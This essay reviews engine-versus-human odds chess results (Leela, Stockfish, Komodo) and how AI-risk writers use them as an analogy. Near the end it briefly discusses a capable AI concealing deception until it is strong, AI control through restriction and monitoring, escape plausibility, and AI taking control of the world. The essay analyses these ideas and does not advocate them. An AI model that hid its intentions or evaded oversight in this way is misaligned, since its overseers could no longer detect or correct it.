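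There is little doubt that engines can overcome knight odds at 3+2. In May 2025 Nakamura won his first game against LeelaKnightOdds, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. His score of 12.5 per cent was still better than the 4 per cent that other players in the world's top 50 had managed in 80 games against the same version.

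Nakamura then tried rook odds, but the extra material helped less than he expected. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost again, although he had White in eight of the 14 games. He drew a bullet match at queen odds, which was played at an even faster speed.

Most grandmasters still struggle against engines at blitz, even with larger handicaps. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score over 30 games against Leela, with the engine giving a queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86 per cent in its first 300 games, at 3+0 and similar speeds, so he allowed an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, then came out ahead, after a losing first day. Kaufman recounts that Jaan Ehlvest, who had lost to Rybka at pawn odds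 in 2007, lost 3–1 to Leela at queen odds and 3+0 when he was 63. Ehlvest thought he had moved too fast.

Estimates differ on how quickly this advantage shrinks when the human has more time. Kaufman estimated that 10+5 would be "about balanced" for Nakamura at knight odds. Another member of the thread objected that Nakamura would then have to be 338 Elo points stronger at 10+5 than at 3+2, because his 12.5 per cent score implies a deficit of that size. That gain does look large, given that Kaufman later used Leela's results at rook odds to estimate the whole difference between 3+2 and 90+30 at about 600 points.

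Liang's match gives some support to Kaufman's view. Liang, rated 2687, scored 20 per cent in ten games at 3+2 and 62.5 per cent in four slower games, a rise of 330 rating points. Four games are too few to rely on, and Nakamura has not played the match that would settle the question.

The other rapid results favour Leela. Before Leela was retrained, no engine had beaten a grandmaster in an official match at knight odds and 15+10. Dragon had come closest, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches. Leela beat Lenderman 15–3 at the same speed, a large improvement, but that match was unofficial.

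### Slow games

Benjamin, a veteran of odds matches against Rybka and Komodo, beat Leela by one point in a knight-odds match in January 2025. He had 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He won the first two games. After the first day the developers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, and Leela had the better of the remaining games. It saved the last game with what Kaufman called "a miracle draw" in a discussion thread (Kaufman and Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

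Benjamin was rated 2473, so by the Elo formula Leela performed at about 2430, with an uncertainty of some 150 points either way. Komodo performed at just under 2000 in 2016, at the faster limit of 45+15. Laskos had estimated from engine tests that less than 20 per cent of any gain in normal chess would carry over to knight odds at long time limits. By his figures, even perfect play would have added no more than about 240 points, leaving the engine near 2200. Leela probably passed that level with far from perfect play, and it did not yet have search-contempt. The simplest explanation is that Leela makes humans err more, which Laskos's tests between copies of Stockfish could not measure.

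The best evidence at a full classical time limit comes from Jerusalem, where 19 players faced Leela on 29 November 2025. Blass, who had been sceptical in 2016, organised the event and paid part of the cost. There were prizes for wins and draws, and the players sat together in a club, which ruled out cheating. Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed. At rook odds it won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a performance rating of 2321, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its performance rating against titled players was 2417. Many of the players were juniors, whose official ratings probably understated their strength.

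The humans who won traded into winning endgames, much as Smerdon had. According to Lichess's computer analysis, nobody beat Leela after starting a rook up with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

Blass had doubted that an engine could reach 2200 without a knight, but Leela has now exceeded that level without a rook, at the time limit he had named. Leela can probably also exceed his ceiling of 2400 at knight odds, since a knight is the smaller handicap, but it played only two knight-odds games in Jerusalem. It won both, one against the top-rated player, an international master.

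Kaufman now estimates that knight odds at classical time limits would be fair for a grandmaster rated about 2600, and rook odds for a player rated about 2400. For 45+30, he adds 100 points to each. If he is right, a knight is now about the break-even handicap for a 2700-rated player at close to the speed of Nakamura's 2016 match. Ten years earlier, he had put the break-even handicap for Carlsen at 1.25 pawns. By his estimates, the handicap has nearly tripled, though against a somewhat weaker opponent than Carlsen. Kaufman helps run Leela's odds project and had few slow games to work from, so his current estimates are informed guesses.

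Nakamura's own games show that his forecast was wrong for blitz, and Lenderman's result makes it doubtful for rapid. It may still hold in classical chess for players of his strength. Blass wrote in October 2025, in a post quoted by Ajedrecista (2025), that Leela would still lose to top humans at knight odds with a 90+30 time control. He added that members of the Leela team, including Kaufman, expected Leela to beat top humans at rook odds one day. There is little evidence for either view yet, because the strongest opponent in the classical tests was Benjamin, who was rated more than 300 points below Nakamura's 2016 rating.

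## What do arguments about advanced AI draw from odds chess?

Writers on advanced AI use chess to estimate how far machines can surpass the best humans. They use odds chess to ask whether people with more resources could hold off a more intelligent opponent. They rarely mention the 2016 match. One essay cites Nakamura's two-pawn match of November 2020, but most of the argument is about games in which the engine starts without its queen.

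### Ratings and handicaps as measures of the gap

Ratings give the longer history. The research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), starts with the first complete chess program, which in 1957 had a rating of about 800, roughly that of a human beginner. It took another 49 years for an engine to pass the highest human rating. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, and by July 2020 the top engine on that list had 3558. Engines therefore kept improving for at least 14 years after passing the best human. (The page's summary says 11 years, which does not fit its own dates.)

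These figures give about 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 a year afterwards, so progress did not slow at the human level. The starting point is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a graph that cites no source. The date when engines overtook humans is also uncertain, because Rybka was only 51 points above Garry Kasparov's 2851 and the two ratings came from separate pools.

By Kaufman's estimates, the break-even handicap for a top player nearly tripled between 2016 and 2025. Much of that gain came from training Leela to exploit human mistakes. Engine rating lists would not show this improvement, because their games start level and all the players are engines. Ratings are better for tracking progress over decades, including the years when machines were weaker than people, but handicaps better measure how much advantage the machines' lead gives them against a person.

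Ratings can also show how a small advantage in each game builds up over a match. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues against the idea that diminishing returns to computing will keep AI weak, compares Komodo, rated 3358, with Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

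The 94 per cent figure depends on comparing an engine rating with a human one. If Komodo was really 400 to 600 points stronger than Nakamura, it was 305 to 505 points above Carlsen's peak and could expect to score 85 to 95 per cent against him. Gwern's point still holds at the bottom of that range, since a player who wins 85 per cent of games would win about 97 per cent of five-game matches.

### An amateur against Stockfish

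Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can win with enough extra material, and tested this against Stockfish 14.

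The amateur titotal played Stockfish at the highest level available on Lichess, where the engine took about a second per move. titotal estimated their ratings at about 1100 and 3549 respectively, which gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. At queen odds, titotal won nine games out of ten. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, each side won two games. At rook odds, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2 per cent. A few games at knight odds were hopeless.

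At queen odds, titotal's method against Stockfish was to avoid blunders and trade pieces. By the usual piece values, titotal started ahead by 39 points to 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides traded their knights and bishops, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful because it starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the material.

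Titotal concluded from this that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome. If people caught a hostile AGI early, they might have the world's armies on their side while the AGI still relied on people for electricity and servers. A controllable AI might also defeat a more intelligent uncontrollable one.

A player who is a queen up and makes no serious mistakes will beat anyone, so beyond some point extra skill cannot help the side without the queen. That point is hard to find from ten games, which are consistent with a true win rate of anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. More importantly, the games involved only one engine, which nobody had prepared for odds play.

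### What is an engine's rating without its queen?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated how much playing without a queen would weaken AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They put its rating at about 3500 and, following Kaufman, valued a pawn at 200 rating points. By their estimate, removing the queen should reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it.

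The calculation is in an appendix, and their forecast about AGI does not depend on it. It supports a broader argument that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. They would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Yet AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, found no shortcut to winning, and lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. They expect a superintelligence to do much the same things as people, only better, and within the same physical limits.

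The 200-point figure is the weak part of the calculation. It implies that a queen is worth ten pawns, but Kaufman now values it at about eight f-pawns in the starting position. Eight pawns at 200 points each would reduce AlphaZero's rating to 1900. At 440 points each, the value Kaufman got from Komodo's games against itself, its rating would be slightly below zero.

A piece's value in rating points also depends on how strong the players are. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near international master level, but perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds.

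Leela's results allow a more direct check. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman cites a survey of Leela's queen-odds games at 3+2 from March and April 2025. To break even, a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black.

These numbers cannot be set directly beside 1500, because Lichess ratings run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Leela Chess Zero gives one performance, at odds of a queen for a knight, on four scales: 2614 in FIDE classical, 2582 in FIDE blitz, 2860 in Lichess blitz and 3036 in chess.com blitz. If the 246-point difference between Lichess blitz and FIDE classical also holds at queen odds, the break-even ratings become about 2520 and 2360. This agrees with Kaufman's remark in December 2025 that a human needed "close to IM-level strength" to break even at queen odds in blitz. (An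 IM, or international master, is typically rated about 2400.)

The speed of the games also matters. The last row of the table assumes that Kaufman's 600-point difference between 3+2 and 90+30 games at rook odds also holds at queen odds, which nobody has tested.

| Engine without its queen | Approximate FIDE rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1500 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 200 points per pawn |
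| Stockfish 14 | 700 | titotal's ten games, by the Elo formula |
| Leela at 3+2 | 2360–2520 | Kaufman's survey, converted from Lichess |
| Leela at 90+30 | 1760–1920 | The row above, minus 600 |

In blitz, a grandmaster rated 2500 could therefore expect to score only 47 to 69 per cent against Leela without its queen, depending on who had White, which is far from crushing it. In classical games, the same grandmaster could expect about 97 to 99 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are probably right about classical chess, even though their calculation underrates an engine trained for these odds. They may also be right about AlphaZero itself, which had no such training.

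### Engines built for the handicap

Another amateur, rated 1300, also beat Stockfish at queen odds and describes the experience in *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*. Stockfish was not designed to play without a queen, and the essay compares it to Lionel Messi with his legs tied, who falls over because he still tries to play a normal game. The amateur expected to lose to Carlsen at queen odds, because a human would adapt, and predicted that an engine trained to play with less material would also win easily.

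That prediction now looks right. Leela's ordinary networks had also played badly with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the problem was worst without bishops, which the network "seemed to hallucinate" back onto the board, so it neglected its pawn weaknesses. Something similar might explain why titotal found two missing bishops so much easier to exploit than a missing rook.

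Retraining took fairly few resources. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman reports that volunteers retrained existing strong networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games each, and that he runs most of the bots at home. He usually loses to the queen-odds version at blitz but usually wins at rapid. This is the most difficult result for anyone reassured by titotal's nine wins, because a hobby project turned an opponent that a casual player could beat into one that troubles masters, without changing the handicap.

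Skill still can't overcome every handicap, because finding good moves helps less when there are few to choose from. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 normal games of chess, lost several times at queen odds and gave up, but later beat Leela in nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner could check that each one was harmless.

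That essay's author downloaded Leela's games to compare results by handicap and rating, and thinks the results overstate the engine's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to harder odds, while those who lose keep trying. Many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Even so, the author recommends playing Leela to anyone who assumes structural advantages usually beat intelligence. Leela might become stronger by studying a particular opponent's past games.

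### Where the analogy breaks down

Chess has no secret information, new technology or defections. As titotal acknowledged, all of these exist in the real world and favour the more intelligent side. An army can lose its advantage in ways that a chess player with an extra queen cannot, because its opponent can invent a better weapon or persuade some of its soldiers to change sides.

One of titotal's readers objected to the assumption that people would catch a rogue AI early. Detecting deception is a contest of intelligence, and a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was still weak. In odds chess, both players agree to the handicap before the first move. In a conflict with an AI, people might not know that the game had started, and the AI might use that time to reduce their advantage. This objection weakens the analogy more than any improvement in Leela could, because it concerns whether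 people would have the extra queen at all.

Other differences favour the humans. The imbalance in a real conflict could be far larger than a queen, and titotal writes that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". Humans could also add resources during the conflict, or refuse to give an AI access to something it needs, while a chess player has to let the opponent move.

Chess may also leave too little room for new ideas. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* presents the queen-odds argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a reply there, Matt Clancy suggested looking at Go, which is often said to have many more possible strategies. If machines found more ideas that people had missed in Go than in chess, this would suggest that superintelligence is more powerful in more open environments. AlphaZero's use of familiar chess openings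 would then be a poor guide to what an AI might discover in science or war.

Odds chess also has little to do with some disagreements about AI safety. Researchers in AI control want to get useful work from AI systems they do not trust by restricting and monitoring them, which resembles giving the AI a handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* considers whether Leela's results count against this idea and concludes that they mostly do not, because its view of how plausible escape is for AI systems near human level already matches that of control researchers. Its doubts are about what happens under the restrictions, where people may be unable to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good, and may keep making the AI cleverer when it fails.

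### Winning without understanding every position

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* draws a different lesson from a fortress in which White has more material but Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see the draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search comes close to the 50-move rule, which ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

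Stockfish would still beat any human in an even match. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise take control of the world without being better than people at everything. Its example is an AI that outperforms people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that were then hard for AI models.

A commenter explained that the weakness has lasted because Stockfish's developers test each change in games the engine plays against itself, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. This supports the essay's argument, since the developers could ignore the flaw and still have an engine that no human can beat. The commenter thought a slightly weaker version of Stockfish could avoid the flaw. The essay's author suspected a deeper problem, because engines also fail on some composed puzzles hundreds of moves long that people can solve by seeing that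 every move is forced.

Such flaws matter more when the human starts ahead. A person with a large enough advantage can look for positions that a machine handles badly, as Smerdon did in his knight-odds match against Komodo.

But a developer can also train an engine to do this to people. In the queen-for-knight games of early 2026, Leela often steered toward closed positions in which its opponents could not see how to win without giving material back. Even the players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.
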